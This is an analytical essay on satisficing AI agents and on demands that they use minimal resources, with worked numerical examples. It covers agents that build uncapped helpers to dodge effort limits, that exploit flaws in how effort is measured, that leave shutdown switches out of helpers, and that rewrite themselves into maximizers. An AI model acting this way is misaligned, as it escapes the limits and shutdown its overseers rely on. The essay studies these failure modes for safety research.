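# How a demand for minimal resource use can turn a satisficing agent back into an optimizer

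## What a satisficer is, and three ways to ask it to be frugal

An agent satisfices when it sets a level of value that counts as good enough, considers its options one after another, and takes the first that reaches the level. The American social scientist Herbert Simon described the idea in 1955 and named it a year later, blending "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option at or above such a level. The usual contrast is with a maximizer, which picks the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

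Simon wanted to describe how people and firms make decisions. AI safety researchers took up the idea because a machine that stops at good enough seems less likely to go to extremes. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, explained the appeal with an AI that makes paperclips. A maximizer would try to get as much value as it could out of the universe. A satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips would meet that target once it was 90% sure of having built ten, since 90% of ten is nine.

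People who like this picture often add a further demand, that the agent use as few resources as possible to reach its target. Minimizing resource use is as much an optimization problem as maximizing a result, though it sounds as modest as satisficing. An agent that has given up looking for the best result might therefore look just as hard for the adequate result that uses the fewest resources. Whether it does, and whether that causes any harm, depends a good deal on how we word the demand. In ordinary speech, people treat at least three wordings as equivalent, though they lead to different choices.

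### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows his options and their consequences, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do such calculations when a choice has any complexity. His replacement starts with an agent who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of scoring them on a fine scale. Someone selling a house, for example, might consider any offer of $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything lower unsatisfactory.

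Simon himself raised an obvious objection, which is that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. He answered first that extra money may matter less as the price rises, so a two-valued scale is a fair approximation. His second answer was that a seller often can't compare the two offers, because offers come in one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. This second answer describes the characteristic form of satisficing, in which options arrive in some order and the agent takes the first satisfactory one. A house seller considers offers in the order buyers make them. A chess player's choice depends on which moves he thinks of first, and Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict that.

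The rule saves a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where sixteen moves (eight by each player) allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a good move rather than the best one, he cut the lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each position.

The threshold for what counts as good enough, which Simon called the "aspiration level", can change. It tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe the procedure as setting a threshold, searching until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, adjusting the threshold and searching again. They also note that Simon's 1955 paper does not name this procedure. He introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1956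 sequel, which showed how an organism with very limited mental powers could use the procedure to stay alive. Writers have since used the word in many ways, and Artinger and colleagues report that the broadest covers any way of deciding that does not rely on optimization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses a narrower definition, close to Simon's 1955 rule, in which satisficing means going through the available options until one meets or exceeds a threshold set beforehand.

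Satisficing involved a kind of frugality from the start. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways of building a decision model that someone can compute. One keeps optimization but simplifies the world until the optimum can be computed. The other keeps more of the world's detail and accepts decisions that are good enough, with a reasonable amount of computation. Simon's agent saves effort by stopping early, but it only has to keep computation reasonable, not minimize it.

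### Value, cost and three formulas

Some notation makes the later cases easier to compare. Let x stand for an option, u(x) for its value and n(x) for its cost, that is, the resources it uses up: money, energy, time, or whatever else the designer has decided to count. Let u₀ be the threshold. The satisfactory set is then every option with

u(x) ≥ u₀.

A maximizer picks the option with the largest u(x), and a satisficer takes the first member of the satisfactory set it finds. Neither rule depends on resource use, so a plan that reaches the threshold belongs to the satisfactory set no matter how many resources it consumes.

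In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong argued that the definition of a satisficer doesn't make it frugal, despite the common intuition that such an agent makes the minimum effort needed to reach its goal and disturbs the world no more than it must. He said that anyone who wants this property has to specify it. A reader with the username Vaniver replied with a specification, under which a satisficer needs a sequence for considering solutions as well as a value function and a threshold. A "well-behaved" satisficer considers solutions in ascending order of effort and harmful side effects. Asked to keep a room at the right brightness, it would very early consider adjusting the curtains, much later consider launching a satellite to block the sun, and almost certainly stop before it considered destroying the sun.

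The simplest way to write frugality down is as a resource cap, a fixed limit B on what the agent may use:

u(x) ≥ u₀ and n(x) ≤ B.

The agent gains nothing by using less than the limit. Simon's 1955 paper describes a similar rule, borrowed from linear programming, a technique for planning under constraints. A wartime mobilization plan is feasible if it needs no more workers or steel-making capacity than the country has. If the planner asks only that the pay-off exceed some given amount, the pay-off becomes one more inequality to check, and once a plan passes, the planner doesn't have to find out whether a better one exists. So a capped satisficer is still a satisficer, with one threshold for value and another for resource use.

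A resource price works differently. It subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of resource and tells the agent to

maximize u(x) − λn(x).

Simon also considered something like this, a weighted sum of the pay-off and the cost of finding alternatives. He set it aside because real agents seldom know the costs or the weights, a point on which many economists disagreed with him. Another reader of Armstrong's post defined a satisficer as an agent whose utility function contains a negative term for disruption and effort. By the formula, though, that agent is a maximizer of a new quantity, and the threshold u₀ no longer appears.

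Resource minimization keeps the threshold and asks for the lowest cost among the options that reach it:

minimize n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ u₀.

Vaniver summed up the well-behaved satisficer in nearly these words, adding that such an agent is in effect solving two optimization problems at once. Requiring a strict minimum would lose the ease of computation that made satisficing attractive, so Vaniver preferred a looser version in which the sequence of proposals only *generally* rises in effort.

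Mixtures of this sort are common in engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hybrid methods in machine learning that optimize one measure and satisfice the rest. For example, a program that sorts examples into categories might maximize its accuracy while its running time and rate of false alarms only have to be acceptable. Resource minimization is a hybrid that minimizes resource use and only requires value to be acceptable. Simon would have classed it as "substantive" rationality, the kind that economics usually assumes. In a later paper, he defined this as behaviour appropriate to given goals within given constraints, and his example was a problem of minimizing a cost.

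### Five plans

A small example shows how far the formulas come apart. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent has five plans.

| Plan | Value u | Cost n | Reaches 10? | Within a cap of 5? | u − n | u − 0.5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | no | yes | 6 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 4 | yes | yes | 6 | 8 |
| C | 11 | 3.9 | yes | yes | 7.1 | 9.05 |
| D | 14 | 9 | yes | no | 5 | 9.5 |
| E | 20 | 15 | yes | no | 5 | 12.5 |

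The threshold rules out only plan A. Which of the other four a plain satisficer chooses depends on the order in which it considers them. It stops at B if it starts from the top of the table, and at E if it starts from the bottom. E uses the most resources of any plan but still satisfies the agent's rule, which is the main reason to add some demand for frugality.

A cap of 5 leaves B and C. The agent may take either, and going up the table, it now skips E and D and stops at C. The difference in resource use between B and C doesn't affect its choice. One weakness of the cap is that someone has to choose the number. With a cap of 3, no plan would pass both tests, and the agent would have to lower its threshold, look for more plans, or give up.

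Resource minimization admits only C, excluding B because its resource use is 0.1 higher. This choice is hard to dispute because C is also worth more than B, but the rule ignores the extra value and would still choose C if it were worth exactly 10. The agent also can't stop when it reaches C. It must check the rest of the list, or know by some other means that nothing on it uses less.

With a penalty of 1 per unit, plan C scores highest, at 7.1, so the penalty and the minimum happen to select the same plan. If the penalty is halved, plan E scores 12.5 against 9.05 for C, and the agent takes the plan that uses the most resources, although its instructions penalize every unit. The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.81, so a designer who meant to set it to 1 and set it to 0.8 would already get plan E. Setting the penalty too high causes a different problem. At 2, plan A wins with a score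 of 4, but A isn't good enough by the agent's original standard.

The three rules differ in optimization pressure, meaning how strongly each selects for extreme values of some measured quantity. The cap puts no pressure on cost once cost is below 5. Minimization puts pressure on cost however low it gets, but none on value above 10. A price puts pressure on value minus weighted cost, and if the price is low, an extreme value of that difference may well come from an extreme plan.

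### What "full optimization" can mean

People who worry that an agent will "fully optimize" may mean that its rule accepts only the single best option and rejects even close alternatives, that it searches hard for tiny gains, or that it keeps gathering resources. Most stories about machines that get out of control are based on the last of these.

*Mild optimization* (2025), an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, gives an example in which all of these occur together. The task is to paint one car pink. What the entry calls a mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Suppose instead that an AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing, but the AI still has a reason to continue, because it can never be quite certain that the car is pink and it ranks a plan with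 a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If it can always raise the odds a little by using a little more energy, it will end up using all the energy there is. The rule selects the plan most likely to succeed, the search continues for ever smaller gains in probability, and each gain uses more resources. People understandably treat this whole chain as one thing.

Resource minimization breaks the chain, because an agent that has to reach 10 with the least resource use has no reason to accumulate energy or money, as long as n(x) counts them. Its rule still singles out one best option. How hard it has to search depends on the options. With five plans in a table, it only has to find the lowest number in a column. If it can keep inventing plans, one with an n(x) of 3.89 would displace C, one with 3.889 would displace that, and the rule sets no stopping point. The entry describes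 the same problem in an AI that paints the car while trying to get its side effects as close to zero as it can, since a search that hard tends to break any measure with even a subtle flaw. A resource-minimizing agent could be an optimizer in the strictest sense, with exactly one acceptable answer, and still use very little.

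## The agent told to reach its target with the least effort

People usually ask an agent for the least effort because an agent with a small goal may otherwise never have a reason to stop. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Then it can run a second batch of tests in case the first went wrong, and then a third. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the agent has no other goal, so it keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources to test with. Bostrom repeated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a target of a million paperclips. A reasonable AI, including the one that had to paint one car pink, never puts the probability that it has failed at exactly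 zero, so it always expects more from another check than from halting.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions in both cases. The agent with 32 paperclips continues forever only if continuing has no relevant downside, and the agent with a million might stop if its goal included a penalty for plans with very wide effects on the world. Even a tiny downside can be enough. Suppose the agent starts with a one in a thousand chance of having failed, and each recount halves the remaining chance of failure. If success is worth 1, the first recount is worth 0.0005, the second 0.00025, and so on without ever reaching zero. If recounting has no downside, the agent never stops. If each recount sets the agent back by a millionth of the value of success, it stops after nine, because the ninth recount gains about two millionths and the tenth would gain slightly less than one millionth.

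So even a very small penalty on resource use fixes this agent's behavior. A weaker instruction has no effect, such as telling the agent to make success as likely as possible and, among equally good plans, to choose the one that uses the fewest resources. The second half of that instruction applies only when two plans tie for the best chance of success, and no plan has the best chance because adding another recount always improves it. Resource use affects the agent's choice only if the agent weighs it against certainty or treats some level of certainty as enough.

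A reader in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested requiring the AI to be only between 89% and 95% certain of success, and also limiting its computing, its energy and the area it could touch. The same reader conceded that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still thought such an AI extremely difficult to constrain. The discussion's opening notes mention short time horizons as another possible remedy, since they make building infrastructure less worthwhile than working directly on the task. A strict deadline stops the agent from endlessly recounting its results, because nothing it does afterwards can change whether it succeeded in time. Until the deadline, though, the agent has as much reason as ever to gather resources.

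### What a threshold leaves open

Suppose, then, that the agent may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This lets the agent stop at 0.95, but as *Mild optimization* points out, it doesn't have to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies. A plan that converts half the solar system into paint factories is therefore as acceptable as one that uses a tin of paint and a brush.

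Before he wrote *Defining a limited satisficer*, Stuart Armstrong illustrated the problem with an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it within a minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might just press the button, or it might first write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction or build another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these reach 0.5, so Armstrong concluded that the agent's behaviour was undefined.

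The demand for least effort therefore seems to complete the definition. It would rule out the cream cheese, which takes more effort than pressing a button and doesn't help.

### From an ordering to a minimum

Vaniver's well-behaved satisficer, which considers solutions in ascending order of effort and harmful side effects, looks like a small change to Simon's rule. The agent still takes the first option that reaches u₀ and never compares two options with each other. It ends up at a minimum all the same, and the proof takes only a few lines. Number the options so that

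n(x₁) ≤ n(x₂) ≤ n(x₃) ≤ …

and suppose the agent stops at option number t. Every option with a lower cost came earlier in the list, and the agent rejected each one because it fell short of u₀. No satisfactory option can therefore cost less than the one the agent has taken. The ordering has turned the satisficer into a resource minimizer.

The agent now optimizes when it lists the plans in order of effort, rather than when it chooses one. If the supply of plans is open-ended, finding the remaining plan that takes the least effort each time is itself a search for a minimum, and probably a harder search than the one Simon wanted to avoid.

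Vaniver's looser version, in which effort only generally rises, avoids most of this work and loses very little. Suppose the list may place a dearer option ahead of a cheaper one only when their costs differ by no more than some margin δ. If the agent stops before it gets to the cheapest satisfactory option, the option it took can cost at most δ more. In the earlier table of five plans, B cost 4 and C cost 3.9. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may take either and never has to find out which is cheaper. It will still consider the curtains long before the satellite, because those two differ by so much that even a crude sorting puts them in the right order. (A random choice weighted towards cheap plans would be another way to relax the minimum.)

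Neither version sets an upper limit on effort. If the curtains don't darken the room enough, the agent moves down the list until something works. One of Armstrong's readers raised this problem for a satisficer facing an opponent. The satisficer does little while its threshold is easy to meet, but if another agent starts working to push its value down, it will use everything it has to stop that agent. Armstrong replied that this was exactly the behaviour he wanted to avoid. He wanted an agent that would accept failure if it couldn't succeed without disrupting the world. A resource minimizer uses the least that success requires, even if that means launching a satellite, whereas an agent with a resource cap would leave the room too bright.

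### The same problem as maximizing on a budget

Economists know resource minimization as expenditure minimization, in which a consumer reaches a target utility at the lowest cost. They teach it alongside the more familiar problem of getting the most utility from a fixed budget. *Lecture 10*, a set of economics course notes, presents both problems. Under fairly ordinary conditions, they have the same solution.

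In *Consumer Choice 2*, Mark Dean introduces the conditions with a story he credits to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. The furthest a turtle can travel in a day is one kilometre, and the shortest time in which it can travel a kilometre is one day. One of these can be true without the other if the turtle can be lazy or can teleport. If it covers a kilometre by noon and can get no further that day, its furthest distance is still one kilometre, but its shortest time is half a day. If it needs a full day for the first kilometre and can then jump another instantly, its shortest time is still one day, but its furthest distance is two kilometres. Dean rules out both cases by assuming that utility always rises with consumption and never jumps.

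With those assumptions, the argument also applies to an agent choosing plans. Suppose plan x* reaches u₀ with the lowest possible resource use, n*. If another plan had a higher value and used no more than n*, the agent could scale that plan back slightly, give up a little of the extra value, and reach u₀ with less than n*. That contradicts the definition of n*, so x* must be the most valuable plan that uses at most n*. Conversely, suppose x* is the most valuable plan within a resource budget B. If another plan had the same value and used fewer resources, the agent could use the resources saved to improve it and get more value than x* provides. So x* also uses the fewest resources of any plan with its value.

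If an agent has to paint the car with a 0.95 chance of success using as little energy as possible, and this takes 4 units, it makes the same choice as an agent that has 4 units and has to maximize its chance of success. Someone who saw only that choice couldn't tell which instruction the agent had. The conditions hold reasonably well here because the chance of success can rise smoothly with the energy used, even though the car ends up either pink or not. They hold less well for a short list of ready-made plans. If a second plan used 3.9 units, like C, but was worth only 10, a resource minimizer with a threshold of 10 would have no preference between the two, while a maximizer limited to 3.9 units would choose C.

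An agent told to use minimal resources is therefore still a maximizer, limited to just enough resources to reach the target. A maximizer with a small limit is much less alarming than one with no limit, but here the task determines the limit, and nobody has approved it in advance. If the task requires twice the resources, the agent uses twice as much to deliver the same result, whereas an agent with a fixed limit would deliver less.

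A fixed budget doesn't make a maximizer frugal, either. *Lecture 10* proves that a consumer who can always find a slightly better purchase nearby will spend all his money, since anything left over would buy an improvement. Likewise, a maximizer with a cap of 5 units will try to use all 5. A satisficer with the same cap has no reason to, because it gains nothing from using more once it has a plan that passes both tests.

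A resource price matches the other two rules only under a stronger condition. The matching price is the extra value that one more unit of budget would buy, and it is sure to exist only if value is concave, which roughly means that each further unit of resource adds no more value than the one before. The five plans don't meet this condition. If the threshold were 12, the satisfactory plan that uses the least resource would be D, which has a value of 14 and uses 9 units. A maximizer with a budget of 9 would also choose D. But no price per unit leads to D, because plan E scores higher at any price below 1 and plan C scores higher at any price above about 0.59. A designer who wants D can therefore get it by setting a target or a budget, but not by adjusting a penalty.

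### A target the agent meets exactly

Dean lists "no excess utility" as one property of expenditure minimization. A consumer who wants to reach a target level of utility as cheaply as possible reaches it exactly (economists say the threshold binds), because he could save money by trimming any excess.

An agent that minimizes resource use will accept avoidable failures once it reaches its required chance of success. Suppose each unit of resource halves the chance of failure, so that the chance of success after n units is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Reaching 95% takes about 4.3 units, and reaching 99.9% takes about 10. An agent with a threshold of 95% uses 4.3 units and fails one time in twenty. Even if resources are plentiful, it won't use the other 5.7 units that would reduce its failures to one in a thousand, because its rule gives no credit for exceeding the threshold.

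A plain satisficer often does better than its target without trying to. If it comes across plans in random order, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first one it finds above 95% will have a 97.5% chance on average. Over a thousand tasks, it fails about 25 times and the resource minimizer about 50. The designer may have set 95% as the lowest acceptable chance of success and expected most plans to exceed it, but an agent that also minimizes resource use will usually choose a plan close to 95%.

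The agent minimizes effort by removing safety margins. A spare part, a second inspection or a reserve battery raises the chance of success but uses resources, so the agent drops it if the plan has a 95% chance of success without it. The agent also drops qualities that people want in the result but the value function doesn't measure. If u measures only whether the car is pink, the agent will choose the cheapest paint that counts as pink, even if it peels in a month.

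The designer can foresee this fault. If he knows that the agent will deliver exactly what he asks for, he can ask for 99.9% and accept that it will use 10 units. He can also put durability into the value function. The agent doesn't always stop right at the threshold. Plan C was worth 11 when 10 was enough, because the satisfactory plan on the list that used the fewest resources happened to be a better one. The problem is worse when the agent can only estimate its chance of success. A plan that truly has a 93% chance and uses fewer resources than any true 95% plan will sometimes look like a 95% plan, and the resource minimizer will then prefer it because it uses less.

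### The plan that only looks cheapest

Errors in measuring resource use have a similar effect, whose size can be calculated. Suppose an agent has a thousand plans that all reach the threshold and all truly use 10 units. It measures each plan's resource use with an independent error, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the measurements fall between 9 and 11, and they are right on average. An agent that picks a plan at random will, on average, expect to use 10 units and actually use 10. The resource minimizer picks the plan with the lowest measurement. Since all the plans truly use the same amount, it picks the one whose resource use it has underestimated most.

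Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how large that error will be. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is, on average, about

(0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

For a thousand plans, ln N is 6.91 and ln(ln N) is 1.93, so the bracket comes to 1.342 and its fourth power to 3.24. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the lowest error averages −3.24, and the chosen plan appears to require an effort of about 6.8 when it actually requires 10.

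| Number of plans | What the chosen plan appears to cost | What it truly costs | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.46 | 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 6.76 | 10 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.13 | 10 | 4.87 |

The figure for ten plans agrees with the exact value of 1.539 in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which also gives an upper bound of √(2 ln N). Searching more plans makes the agent underestimate the effort of its chosen plan by more, but the error grows slowly. By the upper bound, the agent would need more than 10²¹ plans before its chosen plan appeared, on average, to take no effort.

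In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler described how the option that ranks best on imperfect estimates tends to disappoint, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased. A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), adds that the curse means the optimizer expects too much, not that it has chosen badly. A reader's comment under the post describes the version closest to resource minimization, in which builders bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. The winner has probably underestimated the cost and will probably lose money. The post's author replied that economists call this the winner's curse and that the mathematics is similar.

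When a thousand plans would each use 10 units of resources, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one with the lowest estimate. The harm comes when someone relies on that estimate and sets aside 7 units for the job. When the plans' true resource use varies, minimization brings a real saving as well as a false one. Suppose true use also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement errors are as before. The lowest estimate among a thousand plans is now about 5.4 units, and that plan truly uses about 7.7 on average. The agent saves 2.3 units compared with a random pick, but its estimate implies a saving of 4.6. In a correction to their paper (2007), Smith and Winkler reported the same tendency in their own simulations, where the disappointment shrinks slowly as the true values of the options move further apart.

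Smith and Winkler propose starting from a prior belief about how the true values vary and using Bayes' rule to adjust each estimate towards it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains this remedy for general readers. In the example just given, the agent would move every measured cost halfway towards 10, so 5.4 would become the correct 7.7. The remedy works if the agent knows how large its errors are.

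The agent may not know, and its errors may differ in size. Suppose that 990 of the thousand plans are ordinary ones that truly take 10 units of effort, which the agent estimates with a standard error of 1. The other ten are strange plans that truly take 14 units, estimated with a standard error of 5. The lowest estimate averages about 6.8 among the ordinary plans and about 6.3 among the strange ones. An agent that picks the lowest estimate will choose a strange plan slightly more than half the time, although strange plans make up 1% of the list and take 40% more effort. The agent chooses badly here because picking the lowest estimate favours the plans it understands least, and in practice those are the most likely to have side effects nobody thought to measure.

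A resource cap also lets in some error, but much less if the cap is generous. In the earlier example of a thousand plans that all truly use 10 units, an agent that takes the first plan measured at 11 or less will underestimate that plan's use by about 0.3. This figure stays the same if the list grows to a million, because the agent stops at the first plan that passes. If the cap is tightened to 9, only plans underestimated by at least 1 unit can pass, and the expected underestimate rises to about 1.5. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes the same bias in estimates of value, noting that anyone who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold will tend to overvalue it. Satisficing therefore doesn't remove the bias, but it does stop it from growing with every plan the agent examines.

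### Would an agent that minimized true cost be harmless?

A defender of least effort could say that these problems come from measuring effort badly. An agent that minimized the resources it actually used would surely be safe, because large-scale harm takes a lot of resources. Seizing a galaxy takes an enormous amount of energy, so an agent that wants to make ten paperclips with as little energy as possible will leave the galaxy alone.

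An agent that can make ten paperclips by bending some wire doesn't need a galaxy, and its least-effort rule penalizes any step toward getting one. It also has no reason to recount the paperclips once it is as certain as required that there are ten.

This reply depends on which resources the agent counts. In the paper with the 32 paperclips, Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could seize resources in space with little effort. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, it could gradually colonize much of the observable universe by building and launching just one. If the agent counts only the resources it spends itself, colonizing the galaxy takes no more than that one probe. This is still more than it needs to make ten paperclips. For a difficult task, though, launching a probe might take less than the alternatives, because the labour of the billion machines that follow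 isn't counted. If the agent also counts everything the copies consume, colonizing the galaxy takes as many resources as the defender supposed.

A designer can also go wrong by telling the agent to minimize its net energy use, meaning the energy it spends minus the energy it collects. The agent can push this figure below zero by building power stations, and then it has no reason to stop building them, because minimizing net energy use is the same as maximizing the energy surplus.

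Smaller-scale harm doesn't require exotic technology. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the whole idea tacitly assumes that interfering with the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and making ten paperclips while killing everyone differ only slightly in effort, a satisficer may take whichever it finds first. A strict minimizer has the advantage of noticing the slight difference and avoiding the extra work, but this gives it no reason to avoid harm that saves work. If dumping a factory's waste in a river is cheaper than treating it, and the measure of resource use doesn't include the river, a resource minimizer will dump the waste every time. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong suggested a relevant test, which is to give the agent imaginary destructive powers that take no resources to use and check whether it would use them. An agent that refrains from harm only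 because harm takes resources would fail whenever using the powers saved it some.

The defender therefore needs a measure of effort that leaves nothing important out. It would have to include what other people lose, what the agent's machines and their copies go on to consume, and the agent's own thinking. If thinking weren't counted, the agent could use any amount of computing to find a plan that scored one unit lower. A contributor to *Superintelligence 12* who proposed an energy limit faced the same requirement, writing that the limit would "(somehow)" include all activity under the AI's control. The contributor wasn't sure how much safety the idea would provide. A cap also needs a good measure, but an agent under a cap looks for any plan below the limit, while a minimizer compares all the plans it can find and prefers the one with the lowest figure, which may be low because the measure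 has missed something.

*Mild optimization* discusses a similar case, in which an agent tries to reduce its side effects down to the twentieth decimal place. It advises the designer to aim for a perfect measure of side effects, assume the measure is flawed anyway, and have the agent stop once its side effects are fairly small, because an agent that isn't trying hard to lower the measure is less likely to find the flaw. The same advice applies to a measure of resource use. In the example of the equal plans, increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to a million lowered the apparent resource use by another 1.6 units but left the true resource use unchanged.

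## The agent that saves effort by building a harder-working helper

The self-copying probe is an extreme case of a helper that uses far more resources than its maker spent on building it. An agent that minimizes only its own effort can avoid a job by handing it to such a helper. Writers on AI safety first made a version of this argument against satisficers in general. Armstrong's worry in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* was that an agent able to rewrite itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If E(U) stands for expected utility, then in general

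E(U, given a maximizer) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer).

A satisficer sometimes passes over the decision with the highest expected utility, so replacing it with a maximizer can't lower expected utility. Armstrong made an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers. A satisficer that has found a strategy for reaching its threshold could also reach it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the new agent to carry out the strategy. Armstrong argued that becoming a maximizer is easier if the strategy is complicated and the change is simple.

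The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is one of the satisfactory options, and a plain satisficer has no preference for the easiest one. As a reader of the post pointed out, Armstrong's conclusion follows if the agent considers easy options first and changing itself is easy. The argument therefore applies most directly to a frugal satisficer.

### Sally's game show

Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer has a reason to change even if it doesn't care about effort. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses.

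As a satisficer, Sally can't refuse the 9, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, she expects half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it would expect half of 8 plus half of 10, or 9. Only the maximizer's expected total meets Sally's target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

A smaller change would also have worked. Sally could raise her threshold to 10 for the second half of the show, or bind herself to refuse the first prize. A satisficer that chose a whole strategy at the start, instead of one move at a time, would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. One reader added that such an agent is still closer to a satisficer than to a maximizer, since it can take any strategy that reaches the threshold. The game show example still proves that a satisficer can have a reason to change how it decides.

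*Mild optimization* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding. It is reflectively stable if it also would not choose to change that way of deciding or to build an agent that decides differently. The entry classes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer is happy to build another satisficer but may be equally happy to build a maximizer. Armstrong went further in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), writing that satisficers aren't even consistent, since they sometimes prefer to become maximizers, as Sally does.

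Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a plainer version on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they imagine a person who hates doing more work than necessary. He sounds safe, but then he sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand it all his work. They add that an AI that didn't mind work and stopped when the job was done would probably find it just as easy to build such a mind as to do the job itself.

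### What frugality adds

Those two characters behave differently when they face the same choice. Suppose an agent can do a task itself for 100 units of effort, or spend 10 units building a helper that then spends 10,000. Both plans reach the threshold.

| Plan | Agent's own cost | Helper's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does the task | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent builds a helper | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

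A plain satisficer takes whichever plan it considers first. An agent that minimizes its own effort always builds the helper, which saves it 90 units of effort but makes the job use about a hundred times as many resources. Any penalty on the agent's own effort, however small, has the same effect. Capping its effort at 150 units allows both plans, but a cap of 50 allows only the plan to build the helper, so a designer who tightens the limit to be safe would force the agent to delegate.

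If the agent counts the helper's spending as well, all of these choices flip. The minimizer does the task itself, and a cap of 150 excludes the helper. The count doesn't even have to be accurate. If the agent counts a fraction w of what the helper spends, it prefers to delegate only when

10 + 10,000w < 100,

that is, when w is below 0.009. Counting one hundredth of the helper's spending would be enough. The agent would still delegate where it makes sense, for example to a helper that costs 10 to build and spends 50.

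The 10 units are the least certain number in the example. Building a new mind to paint one car surely takes more effort than painting the car. If building the helper took 200 units, an agent that minimized its own effort would do the task itself, while a plain satisficer might still build the helper. For easy jobs, minimizing effort therefore makes delegation less likely. This protection weakens if the agent expects many such jobs, because a reusable helper that takes 200 units to build makes up for that effort after two of them. It weakens further as the agent becomes more capable and building helpers takes less effort.

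Frugality also affects the kind of helper the agent builds. Suppose building a helper takes 10 units of effort, and one more unit would add a spending limit and an instruction to switch itself off afterwards. An agent minimizing its own effort would leave both out. Tim Tyler had already warned in *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009) that someone who switches off a machine may then face its "minions and hired help", still working on the original task. If every helper also passed the job on for 10 units rather than doing it for 100, the job would never get done, so at least one agent in the chain has to be willing to do it.

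### Proposals to make an AI lazy

The forum post *Laziness in AI* suggests laziness as a safeguard, arguing that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world. The AI would lose a great deal of utility for working hard, especially right now. At any moment, half of its utility would depend on keeping its work below some threshold for the next hour. An AI that stayed below the threshold would secure 50% of its utility by the end of the first hour, 75% by the end of the second and 87.5% by the end of the third.

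This caps the agent's own work per hour. The agent in the example could stay within a limit of 20 units an hour either by doing the task over five hours or by building the helper in half an hour.

One reply proposed two ways to measure laziness. The first is for the AI to predict how much physical energy it would take to reach each goal and reject those that need too much. An AI that valued smiles would then speak friendly words to people instead of wiring up their facial muscles. Taken literally, this measure counts energy used by anyone, including the helper's 10,000 units. The second is to minimize the computation the AI uses for planning. Simple plans would be easier for people to understand, but "build something that will handle this" is a very simple plan, and the helper would then do the difficult planning, which this measure doesn't count.

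Another reader compared the proposal to quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its options instead of taking the best one. The reader objected that developers would still have to get the intended goal into the AI, that the AI couldn't do anything very clever, and that small risks would add up. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step in building a bomb, and the bomb takes ten steps, the agent will eventually finish it, after 10,000 actions on average.

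Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce lasting laziness. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a huge international project that penalizes an AI for doing too much on a wide range of practice problems. They predict that this would produce only a "surface patch", which wouldn't survive once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer and could modify itself. Their main reason is that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler than planning to push it only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They cite no experiment for this prediction. Even if they are wrong and training could make an AI hate work, that AI would still have a reason to build a helper to do the work for it.

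### Two meanings of "satisficer"

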